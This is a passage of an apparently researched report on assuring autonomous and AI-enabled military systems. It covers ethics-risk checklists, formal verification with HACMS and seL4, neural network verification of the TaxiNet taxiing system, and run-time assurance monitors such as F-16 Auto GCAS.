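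The matrix's risk column covers the risk to the project's objectives if nobody addresses the issue, rather than the risk to people the weapon might hit. In the worked example, the issue is unjust bias in an algorithm. The rating is "High", the action is to evaluate and remove the bias, and the status is "50% complete". The expected outcome is less risk to the project, for example through more "stakeholder buy-in". The row does not record how biased the algorithm was or is now.

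A completed checklist is therefore poor evidence of how a system behaves, though its defenders could reply that it was never meant to be such evidence. Devitt and colleagues want developers to consider ethical risks, assign each one to somebody and be accountable for dealing with it. These are worthwhile aims, especially since states often conduct their legal reviews of new weapons late in procurement, when a design is expensive to change. But an official who needs evidence of behaviour may accept a completed checklist instead.

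### The Athena AI case study

Athena AI is Australian software meant to help soldiers obey the laws of war. It looks for civilians, signs of surrender or injury, and protected symbols such as the red cross, and alerts the operator that a person or object is not a lawful target. This is a narrower kind of agreement with human values than DARPA's, because the software only has to recognize people and objects that the law protects, not weigh one life against another.

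*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), an article with the same main title as the earlier report, describes how the team worked. A former military legal officer wrote scenarios involving hard decisions based on limited intelligence. Philosophers, lawyers and human-factors experts then discussed how software could apply the law in those scenarios, and produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework that the team reviews every six months. The team also worked through a published set of questions about data, such as what happens if the system mislabels something, and used a matrix to record the risks it found. The developers can trace every neural network to its training data and to its results on footage not used in training.

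Roberson and colleagues say they have created a "genuine ethics-focused culture", but they aren't independent judges. Bornstein works for Athena AI, and most of the others work for the government-funded centre that helped design Athena AI's legal and ethical support. The case also isn't an independent test of the Australian method, because the project began in 2018 and some of its practices went into the method's tools.

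The article leaves testing and evaluation for later and gives no error rates, which a commander would need most. These include how often the software misses raised hands at dusk or a red cross obscured by dust. It would also help to know how often enemies could fool the software, since Devitt and colleagues warn that enemies may falsely display protected symbols to gain an advantage. A missed detection could become more dangerous if operators come to treat the absence of an alert as permission to fire.

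## Proving properties of autonomous systems

Athena AI's developers can trace every network to its training data, but a commander cannot tell from this how the software will behave in untested cases. Some defence researchers want to settle such questions through formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a model of a system meets its specification. A specification states exactly what the system must or must not do.

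Suppose a drone must ignore any command that lacks a valid signature. Testers can send it a million unsigned commands and see it ignore them all, but the next one might still get through. A proof based on a model of the drone would show that no path through the software leads from an unsigned command to the motors. It would cover every command the model allows, including ones testers wouldn't think of, but would apply to the real drone only as far as the model matched it.

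### A proved kernel and isolated partitions

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017, used such proofs to protect vehicles from remote attack. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) is an account by the program's managers. The researchers worked on an open-source quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. Before they began, professional security testers spent six weeks with the program's vehicles and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle.

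The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They proved three properties of the new system:

- the software is memory-safe, meaning that it never uses memory in ways its programmers didn't intend, which rules out a large class of security flaws;
- the quadcopter drops every message that is malformed or comes from an unauthenticated sender;
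- the motor controller eventually acts on every authenticated, well-formed message that reaches the quadcopter.

The third property is needed because a drone that ignored all messages would satisfy the second.

In the next phase, the researchers added seL4, a kernel that had been proved correct, to the computer that handles communications and the camera. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program can access. According to Fisher and colleagues, seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and its proof has about 480,000. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, and the proof, which was checked by a computer, took another 11.

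*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, explains that the team proved the seL4 kernel never behaves in a way its specification doesn't allow. They also proved that, in a suitably configured system, no program can gain more access than the system's policy gives it, or change data or learn another program's data without permission.

Engineers used these guarantees to divide the computer into partitions. One held the verified security-critical code, including everything that communicated with the ground station. Another ran ordinary Linux and the camera software, both unverified. If attackers took over the camera partition, they could reach the rest of the system only through a narrow message channel.

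To test this, DARPA gave the security testers administrator access to the camera partition. In six weeks, they could not break out of it or disrupt either aircraft's flight. In one test they destroyed the camera software in mid-flight, and the quadcopter kept flying. In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission during a similar test, and the safety pilot on board didn't need to touch the controls.

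*A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that testers found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft. Most of the paper's authors worked for the companies and laboratories that built the software, but the testers were a separate team. One team's failure to break in is limited evidence, but these testers had all the source code and design documents, which real attackers often lack.

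### What the HACMS proofs assumed

DARPA describes the testers as "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in their partition. The guarantee holds only if the proofs' assumptions are true. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them, including:

- the hardware works as the formal model predicts;
- a few hundred lines of low-level assembly code are correct;
- about 1,200 lines of start-up code put the kernel into the right initial state;
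- devices that can write to memory directly don't overwrite the kernel.

The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing channels, through which a program can infer secrets from how long operations take. According to the seL4 project, not every property has been proved for every platform and configuration.

An explicit list of a proof's assumptions is useful because engineers can review and test a few assumptions more thoroughly than many thousands of lines of code. The list also indicates where faults are likely to remain. Fisher and colleagues give the example of CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) with a correctness proof. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported 325 bugs in various compilers, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part the proof didn't cover and in the model of the hardware. Six processor-years of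 testing found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code.

Nobody proved that either aircraft as a whole was secure. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between their theorems and the security analysis of the whole system was still informal, and that they assumed the encryption was correct and strong. Because of its particular hardware, the helicopter's flight computer kept a commercial operating system that had no formal proof. Cofer and colleagues made a reasonable engineering argument, though not a formal proof, that this was acceptable because the verified mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

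The requirements also assumed that an authorized user may order anything, even a crash. That makes sense for a military aircraft whose commander may need to sacrifice it, but it means the proofs covered only who could command the aircraft and which programs could interfere with it. They did not establish that an autonomous aircraft would make good decisions.

### Learned components and continual assurance

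The HACMS engineers could isolate the camera software because the aircraft could fly without it. Boeing's taxiing aircraft needs its camera, because its steering software relies entirely on position and heading estimates that a neural network, TaxiNet, makes from the camera's images. If an estimate is wrong, even a verified kernel will still deliver it to the steering software.

To prove that the estimate is right, engineers would need an exact definition of a centreline, which certification also lacks. Training also doesn't normally produce a network that is easy to reason about. Fisher and colleagues advise programmers to develop code and proof together, so that they can choose designs that simplify the proof. With a neural network, training determines most of those choices.

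DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, announced in 2017, sought continual assurance for autonomous systems. DARPA's document *Assured Autonomy* describes this as assurance that engineers give "provisionally at design time" and then keep updating as the system and its environment change.

*Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a briefing for possible contractors, called the results of this approach "conditional evidence". For example, engineers might show that a taxiing aircraft stays on the taxiway as long as its camera images resemble those in its training data. A monitor would then check the resemblance during each trip. If fog made the images too different, the evidence would no longer apply and the aircraft would need to stop or switch to another controller.

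Neema's illustrative targets for the program included handling systems with 100 dimensions and four to six learned components, while existing methods handled ten or more dimensions and no learned components. Another target was to cut the number of physical trials needed for assurance, then 10,000 to 100,000, to a thousandth of that. Proofs and simulations would have to replace the missing trials, and a mistake in the models would be more dangerous because there would be fewer real runs to expose it.

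Collins Aerospace later built a run-time monitor for TaxiNet as part of the program. The program's teams also developed a numerical measure of assurance for taxiing.

### Proving what a small network can output

Engineers can prove narrower properties of a network even without a definition of a centreline. A common one is robustness, which means that the network's label for an image stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Other properties set limits on the output for a given range of inputs.

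A network with one neuron is enough to show how the proofs work. Its input x lies between 0 and 1, the neuron computes h = max(0, 2x − 1), and the output is y = x − h. Suppose we want to prove that y is never negative. A quick estimate takes the lowest x (0) and the highest h (1), and concludes only that y ≥ −1. This is too loose, because x and h can't take those values together. So the tool splits the problem in two:

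- if x ≤ ½, then h = 0 and y = x, which isn't negative;
- if x ≥ ½, then h = 2x − 1 and y = 1 − x, which isn't negative either.

The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete. But each neuron can double the number of cases. Each of the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks has 300 neurons, which gives up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Practical tools therefore use quick estimates wherever they can and split into cases only where the estimates are too loose.

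Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a contest among 13 verification tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The test networks had from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and most of the image networks had between 100,000 and 8 million. The contest allowed about two minutes for each ACAS Xu property, while the original researchers took from seconds to days and didn't finish some.

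The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network's properties are to prove, because difficulty also depends on how much the input can vary. For example, some of the properties for the 138-million-parameter network concern changes to a single pixel. A test on six image classifiers better shows what the tools can settle. The tool that later won the contest had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness checks and ran out of time on 2,994, or about 5%.

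That is impressive, but the researchers had trained these networks specifically to make robustness provable, and the networks weren't very accurate. One classified 84% of a standard set of small images correctly, and the tool could prove robustness for 66% of the set when pixels changed by up to 2 parts in 255. A similar network classified 57% correctly, and the tool could prove robustness for 35% when pixels changed by up to 8 parts in 255.

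Transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, are even harder to verify. Two that classify images had only about 70,000 parameters each, after researchers had simplified them for verification. Some larger networks in the contest also had transformer parts, but only four or five of their input numbers could vary. The small language models in DARPA's triage experiments had roughly 100,000 times as many parameters as the two image classifiers.

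For one of the contest's test problems, researchers joined an aircraft taxiing controller to a second network that generates runway images from four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading and two that represent changes in the surroundings. Tools can then prove properties over ranges of these four numbers instead of thousands of pixels. Such a proof covers every image the generator can produce within those ranges, but not a real photograph of something it never learned to generate, such as a tyre mark.

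A correct answer about the network alone also doesn't prove that the aircraft is safe, because each steering command changes the camera's next image. This contest focuses on networks in isolation, and a separate one covers networks that control a moving system (Sasaki, 2026).

### Searching simulations for TaxiNet's failures

Engineers can also look for failures of the whole aircraft without trying to prove that there are none. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) describes how researchers from Boeing and two University of California campuses did this by connecting a toolkit called VerifAI to a flight simulator. They varied six conditions, including the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day.

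Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many tests started it up to 8 metres away, so for these the researchers required it to get within 1.5 metres in 10 seconds and stay there until the 30-second run ended. VerifAI calculated whether each run broke the rule and how far it was from breaking it. That distance can guide a search toward the worst conditions.

TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55% of about 4,000 randomly chosen runs, and the aircraft left the runway completely in 9.1%. When the researchers looked for causes, they found that TaxiNet performed poorly in the dim early morning and, surprisingly, on clear afternoons, when the runway was bright and easy to see. The aircraft also veered off where another runway crossed its own and hid the markings.

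The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon problem disappeared. They also repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so the fault was in the network, not the steering software.

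Retraining on images from more varied conditions raised the success rate to between 82% and 83%. Adding emphasis on the intersection and the start of the runway raised it to 86% and cut runway exits to 0.5%, but the aircraft tracked the centreline less well on the rest of the runway. When the researchers instead took the network that had reached 82% and trained it further with extra images of the intersection, its success rate fell to 73%.

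| Version of TaxiNet | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on varied images | 82% | 3.9% |
| Same, with more evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with emphasis on problem areas | 86% | 0.5% |

Fremont and colleagues acknowledge that a 14% failure rate is far too high for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was only a prototype. The percentages also depend on the mix of conditions the researchers chose, so they don't predict how often an aircraft would fail at a particular airport. The search was most useful for finding causes. Engineers who know that shadows are the problem can collect images of shadows and use a monitor to detect them.

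### The probability of leaving the taxiway

A search can miss failures. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) instead calculates how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway. It replaces the camera and the network with a table of how often the network was right and how often it made each kind of error, so the analysis doesn't have to model the camera or the network's inner workings.

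The table came from 11,108 images supplied by Boeing. The researchers sorted the aircraft's true position into five strips across the taxiway (far left, left, centre, right and far right) and its heading into left, straight and right. They then counted the network's answers. These are the results for heading:

| True heading | Images | Network's answer: left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
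| Straight | 7,035 | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Left | 2,101 | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Right | 1,972 | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

When the aircraft was heading straight, the network was correct in 4,748 of 7,035 images (67.5%). It wrongly answered "left" in 30% of these images and "right" in only 2%.

The researchers put these rates into a Markov chain, a model that moves between a fixed list of states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each state is mainly the aircraft's position and heading. At each step, the model draws an estimate of both from the table, the controller picks a steering action from these estimates, and the aircraft moves to a new state. A program called a probabilistic model checker then adds up the probabilities of all the paths that lead off the taxiway, defined as more than 8 metres from the centreline.

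Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline, heading straight. The quickest likely way off the taxiway has three steps:

1. The system wrongly steers right, usually because the network mistakes a straight heading for a left one. The probability is about 0.266, and the aircraft is now right of centre and heading right.
2. The system fails to correct the heading and keeps going, which takes the aircraft to the far right. The probability is about 0.199.
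3. It fails to correct the heading again, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The probability is about 0.172.

Multiplying these gives 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 ≈ 0.009. Drifting off to the left is far less likely, so the total chance of drifting off either side within three moves is about 0.9%, based on the published rates and code. The chance that the aircraft turns too far, by more than 35 degrees, is about 1.7% over the same three moves.

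The researchers also tried discarding doubtful images. They had found patterns of activity in the network's neurons that tended to accompany large errors. If an image produced one of these patterns, the system would take another picture, and it would stop after a set number of failures in a row.

Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the check. Among those, the network's success rate on straight headings rose from 0.675 to 0.727, but the rate at which it correctly placed the aircraft right of centre fell from 0.658 to 0.628. Even so, the chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves fell from about 0.9% to 0.4%, and the chance of turning too far fell from about 1.7% to 0.8%.

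This method cleverly avoids the hardest part of the problem. The calculation takes a fraction of a second and would take no longer if the network were a thousand times larger. Developers already measure error rates of this kind, and the result describes the aircraft rather than the network. The result also shows why errors in one direction matter so much, which an overall accuracy figure would hide.

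### What the taxiing proof leaves out

The model checker's arithmetic is exact, but its result is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume the 11,108 images are representative of what the camera will capture and that conditions don't change over time. The error rates could be quite different at an airport with more rain, or with the camera in a slightly different place.

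The VerifAI results give a reason to doubt the second assumption. In those simulations, TaxiNet did well in the late morning and badly on clear afternoons, so an average over all conditions doesn't describe its performance in either. The two groups' figures can't be combined because they tested different versions of the network, but shadows could well affect both.

The Markov chain also draws a new error at every move, without accounting for conditions that persist, such as a shadow that lasts for more than one picture. Whatever caused the first error may still be there for the second and third. If the same conditions cause all three, the chance of the whole sequence could be as high as that of its least likely step, about 17% instead of 0.9%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, but it can't be determined from a table of average error rates.

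The same problem affects the check on doubtful images. If each picture independently had a 17.9% chance of failing, ten failures in a row would happen about once in 30 million attempts. But if a shadow falls across the camera's view, the second picture will probably fail for the same reason as the first. The aircraft would then stop much more often than the model predicts. Stopping is safer than continuing but may block a taxiway.

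Rare errors are another difficulty. None of the 398 images from the far left led the network to place the aircraft on the right, so the model gives that error a probability of zero. With so few images, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. The researchers calculated confidence intervals to allow for limited data, but these also left out errors that never appeared in the images. They couldn't extend the intervals beyond three moves within a two-hour limit.

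The model is also coarse, with only five positions. Its code doesn't define how long a move takes, so nobody can convert the 0.9% into a failure rate per hour or per trip. The researchers planned to use finer divisions and check the model against simulations.

Finally, a proof can't show that the specification is the right one. Fremont and colleagues required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, while Păsăreanu and colleagues allowed up to 8 metres. An aircraft 5 metres off the line would break the first rule but obey the second. Both rules came from Boeing, and each may be right for its purpose, but an official told only that engineers have "verified" TaxiNet wouldn't know which rule they used. Neither rule covers obstacles, so an aircraft could satisfy both and still hit a parked lorry.

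For these reasons, the taxiing result is better described as a careful estimate than as a proof of safety. It is good for comparing two designs, such as TaxiNet with and without the check, because many of the model's faults affect both. It is much weaker evidence for deciding whether to let the aircraft taxi among other aircraft.

### Recent programs and AI-written proofs

DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning program (ANSR) aims to combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning, so that more of a system's behaviour comes from rules that engineers can read and check. This could help with decisions such as when to stop for an obstacle, but less with estimating a position from pixels, which would probably still need a neural network.

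For conventional software, the main task now is to get military programs to use methods that already work. DARPA has applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and in 2025 it began a new push for wider use of formal methods. Procurement has changed more slowly. Fisher and colleagues hoped in 2017 that military contracts would begin requiring proofs of correctness. Fisher reports in *Formal Methods at Scale* that HACMS's success led Congress to direct the Pentagon to study formal methods, which is a much weaker demand.

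The labour that proofs require is one reason for the delay. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 10,000 lines, a proof for a million lines would take more than a thousand person-years, even if the effort grew only in proportion to the code. Specialists are also scarce. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods.

AI could change this, because AI systems can now write long proofs that a computer checks. Software proofs suit them well, since nobody has to trust the author. If an AI system makes a mistake in a proof about a kernel, the checker rejects it, as it would a human's. seL4 describes checking as an easy problem for computers, and its proof checker limits how much code people have to trust. If proofs took less work to write, it would also be easier to keep them up to date when programmers change the software.

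AI-written verification tools need more caution. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and it came second in the 2026 contest. When a tool reports that a network breaks a rule, it has to supply an input that shows the violation, which the organizers can check, but it doesn't have to supply comparable evidence when it reports that the rule holds. The organizers discourage false claims by awarding 10 points for a right answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the right answer generally isn't known in advance. A bug in a verification tool could therefore produce a false proof that nobody notices, whether a person or an AI system wrote the code.

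People will still have to decide what to prove. A correct specification for a kernel is long, and Fisher and colleagues suggest that this is one reason seL4 took so much more work than CompCert. If an AI system writes both the specification and the proof, the checker can confirm only that the two match. Somebody who understands the aircraft must read the specification and check it for omissions, such as the lorry.

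## Limiting behaviour while the system runs

Run-time assurance lets engineers use a controller they can't prove safe, such as a neural network that steers. A trusted monitor watches the controller and replaces or corrects its commands when safety is at risk. Engineers then have to prove only that the monitor and whatever takes over are safe, and they can keep both simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the emerging dominant approach to enforcing safety in real autonomous systems.

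### A controller, a monitor, a backup and a switching rule

The basic design has four parts:

- an unverified controller, such as a neural network, that normally does the job;
- a monitor that measures the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed, and checks for approaching danger;
- a verified backup controller, which may be able to do only one simple thing, such as brake;
- a switching rule that determines whose command reaches the engine, brakes or control surfaces.

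The system repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The unverified controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe if the command went through.
3. If so, the command passes unchanged. If not, the backup takes over.

Engineers also have to decide when the backup should return control to the main controller. If it does so as soon as the danger passes, the main controller may repeat the same error, and the vehicle may switch rapidly between the two and wear out its parts. Some designs instead keep the backup in control for a set time or until an operator has looked into the problem.

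Run-time assurance is attractive mainly because its safety argument doesn't depend on how the unverified controller works. Developers can retrain a network without repeating the proof, whereas ordinary certification approves one finished version. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes ASTM F3269, a standard for uncrewed aircraft that is meant to eventually let developers update complex software without recertifying the aircraft. But Hobbs and colleagues caution that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. A system that had to override its network every few seconds would never finish a mission, even if it avoided crashing.

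### How early the backup must take over

The monitor has to check whether the vehicle can still stop in time, as well as whether it has crossed a boundary, because a crash can become unavoidable before the vehicle has broken any rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading at 100 miles per hour towards a wall two feet away. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash.

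Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s toward a boundary it must not cross. The brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow it by 5 m/s every second. The distance it needs is

distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 m.

The backup must therefore take over at least 50 m before the boundary. If the sensor overstates the distance by 10 m, the monitor will read 50 m when the vehicle is 40 m away. The vehicle will cross the boundary at 10 m/s, half its original speed, and stop 10 m past it. This would happen even if the monitor's logic had been proved correct.

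A common shortcut is to predict where the unverified controller will take the vehicle over the next few seconds and switch to the backup only if the prediction shows a violation. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that inertia and delay can then leave the backup with too little room. In the braking example, at 20 m/s, a monitor that looks two seconds ahead detects a violation only when the vehicle is within 40 m, which is 10 m too late. Looking 2.5 seconds ahead would be enough at that speed, but at 30 m/s the vehicle needs 105 m, so the monitor would have to look 3.5 seconds ahead.

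The safer rule is to switch to the backup at the edge of the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can still keep the vehicle safe. This rule can switch earlier than necessary, since the unverified controller may have been about to brake anyway. Miller and colleagues used reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training) to search for switching rules that stay safe but intervene less. In most of their simulated scenarios, the unverified controller stayed in control significantly more than under existing methods.

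### Filtering and the barrier condition

A switch changes behaviour abruptly, such as from cruising to full braking, while a filter makes the smallest change that keeps the command safe. If the controller commands a sharp right turn that would take a drone out of its permitted area, a filter might substitute a gentler one.

Engineers often build filters from a barrier function, written h(x). Here x is the vehicle's state, and h(x) is a number that is zero or more for every safe state:

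h(x) ≥ 0.

For the braking vehicle, h can be the distance that would be left over after full braking. To keep it from falling below zero, the filter allows only commands that satisfy the barrier condition:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate at which h changes under the command. On the right, engineers choose the function α, which must equal zero when h is zero and grow as h grows. The vehicle may therefore use up room quickly when it has plenty, but may not use any more once none is left. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the controller's original command.

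The table applies this to the vehicle at 20 m/s, with α(h) = 0.5h and, for simplicity, brakes that respond instantly. Negative accelerations mean braking.

| Distance to boundary | Room left after full braking (h) | Fastest h may shrink | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 30 m/s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 20 m/s | 0 (hold speed) |
| 60 m | 20 m | 10 m/s | −2.5 m/s² |
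| 40 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

If the controller commands a constant speed at 60 m, the filter changes the command to gentle braking. It leaves a command to brake at 3 m/s² unchanged, because that is already enough.

Making the smallest change to each command doesn't always minimize interference overall. A switch would not intervene until 40 m, while the filter starts to slow this vehicle just inside 80 m. Engineers can adjust where the filter starts by changing α. With α(h) = 2h, it would start at 50 m and then brake harder.

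Filters are smoother than switches, but they need more computing power and a function h that is correct for the vehicle. Finding such a function is easy for a car on a straight road and hard for a fighter jet near mountains. For complex vehicles, engineers often have the computer repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre during operation and check that it still ends safely. They then don't have to map every safe state in advance, but the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

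### Monitoring the taxiing aircraft

Under DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, Collins Aerospace applied run-time assurance to Boeing's taxiing aircraft, which uses a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. According to Cofer, who led the company's work, three conventional monitors also estimated how far the aircraft was from the centreline. One used GPS, one used edge detection to find the painted line in images, and one used motion sensors. The system used the estimate with the highest confidence to command the aircraft to carry on, slow down or halt.

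The option to slow down is a sensible addition to a plain switch. It gives the network time to recover and shortens the stopping distance, from 50 m to 15 m when the speed is halved in the braking example. It also prevents some unnecessary stops on a runway, where another aircraft may be about to land.

To test the monitors, the team used badly trained networks, including one trained only on morning images that had to steer at four in the afternoon and another trained only on afternoon images that had to steer at noon. The system intervened and kept the aircraft safe in the runs that Cofer presents. Engineers had also used a formal specification to generate the software that chooses between monitors and commands, along with a proof that the software was correct. But Cofer gives no count of how often the monitors missed a problem or stopped the aircraft unnecessarily.

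Cofer also asks whether engineers can define a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they could, largely because GPS was available. But a GPS signal good enough to check the network could probably also steer the aircraft. The network is most useful when GPS is missing, and the system then has to rely on edge detection, which also needs a visible line, or on motion sensors, whose errors accumulate.

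### The flight test of a collision-avoidance network

The later work was on avoiding other aircraft. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a demonstration in which a Boeing test aircraft met a second aircraft acting as the intruder. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each planned a route around it. The monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft, assessed whether each plan kept them far enough apart, and selected a plan. The team tested encounters from several directions, a moving patch of bad weather and a deliberately defective network.

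Engineers had separately analysed the network with a verification tool and found that it always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away. But it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended. Run-time assurance suits this kind of fault well, because a monitor can measure the distance between two aircraft without any information about why the network failed to turn.

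Cofer reports no success rate for the flights, so they show that the design can work in the air but not how reliably. The system got the intruder's position from ADS-B, a signal in which aircraft broadcast their own position. An enemy aircraft would be unlikely to broadcast one, so a military version would need another, equally dependable sensor.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-known success of run-time assurance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has flown on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. Here the unverified controller is the pilot. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the system predicts a collision from navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a digital map of the terrain. At the last moment it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

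In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a turn at almost 9g over Arizona. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, by the latest count. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch gave these figures when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a report from 2 December. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) gives the same figures, so either there have been no new saves for about three years or nobody has updated the public count. The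 F-35 has had the system since 2019, and the US Navy is about to start installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

Hobbs and Li point out that Auto GCAS uses no machine learning. Its record is strong evidence that a simple monitor can safely overrule a complex controller, at least when the danger is the ground, which is fixed and mapped. It is much weaker evidence that a monitor could control the risks of a learned system, which may fail in ways that pilots don't. It may also be easier to design a backup for an unconscious pilot than for a controller that keeps giving plausible but wrong commands.

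### The X-62A's safety limits

The US Air Force and DARPA have let AI agents fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, since December 2022. Its safety system dates from the 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, stabilizes the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. The test school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially", then slowly improve.

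The limits apply to any software, so engineers could change the AI agents and fly them again within hours, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reported. Gray said that all these test flights counted as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal flying in an F-16. Run-time assurance is most useful in cases like this, where it lets researchers learn from software that nobody has shown to be safe.

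The limits leave a lot of room for error because they keep experiments within a smaller range of speeds and manoeuvres than the aircraft can handle. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that would add a filter to these limits. A neural network would fly the aircraft into formation with a crewed jet, while the filter kept the aircraft from hitting the jet or leaving the test area. If the filter failed, the safety trips would disconnect both the filter and the network, and the pilot could take over at any time.

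A drone could use the same limits, but it would have no pilot to hand control to. The X-62A's record therefore supports using run-time assurance in testing more than relying on it in combat. D'Urso (2026) reports in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* that DARPA and the Air Force are now also testing AI on other modified F-16s, again with a human on the loop.

### Whether the monitor can measure the danger in time

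A monitor can only prevent dangers it can measure early enough for the backup to act. Height, speed and distance are good candidates for monitoring because conventional sensors measure them and engineers can use physics to predict how they will change.

Some requirements in Directive 3000.09 suit this approach, such as its limits on the time and area of an engagement. A clock and a position sensor could enforce these limits on a drone even if its targeting software were unverified.

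But neither would stop the drone from attacking a bus inside the permitted area. To prevent that, the monitor would have to recognize a bus, which is the task engineers couldn't verify. Software such as Athena AI could block some of these attacks and might well make the drone safer. But it also relies on neural networks, so it isn't the simple, proved component that the safety argument depends on.

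Run-time assurance covers only the quantities that the monitor measures, so an official who is told that a weapon has it should find out what those quantities are. For example, a drone may have excellent protection against collisions but none against misidentifying a target.

### Whether the monitor fails independently

The monitor is useful only if it keeps working when the controller fails. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous error on one trip in 1,000, and the monitor also fails on one trip in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both happen together on about one trip in a million. If both use the same camera and glare causes both failures, they could happen together on as many as one trip in 1,000, and the monitor would then prevent none of the errors.

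Engineers reduce this risk by giving the monitor its own sensors, computer and methods, as with the three taxiing monitors. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests on small drones in which the safety functions ran independently of the unverified autopilot. Separate computers are not enough if both depend on the same GPS signal, which an enemy can jam, or on the same outdated map.

A faulty monitor can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a failed navigation sensor could, without safeguards, lead Auto GCAS to roll an F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its own inputs, and it must not act if a subsystem it depends on has failed. These checks can test whether each component is still sending a regular signal and whether its readings are physically plausible. But the pilot then loses protection during the failure.

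Small sensor errors are harder to detect, because a reading that is off by 10 m may look plausible. The usual remedy is a safety margin. If engineers know that the sensor in the braking example is never off by more than 10 m, they can make the backup take over at a reading of 60 m. The vehicle will then always stop in time, but it may stop up to 20 m earlier than necessary.

### False alarms

Wider margins cause more false alarms, where the backup takes over unnecessarily. Even rare false alarms matter. Suppose that, without the backup, a pilot would hit the ground on one flight in 100,000, and that the monitor wrongly triggers the backup on one flight in 10,000. Pilots would then experience ten false alarms for every rescue, even though the monitor behaves correctly on 99.99% of flights.

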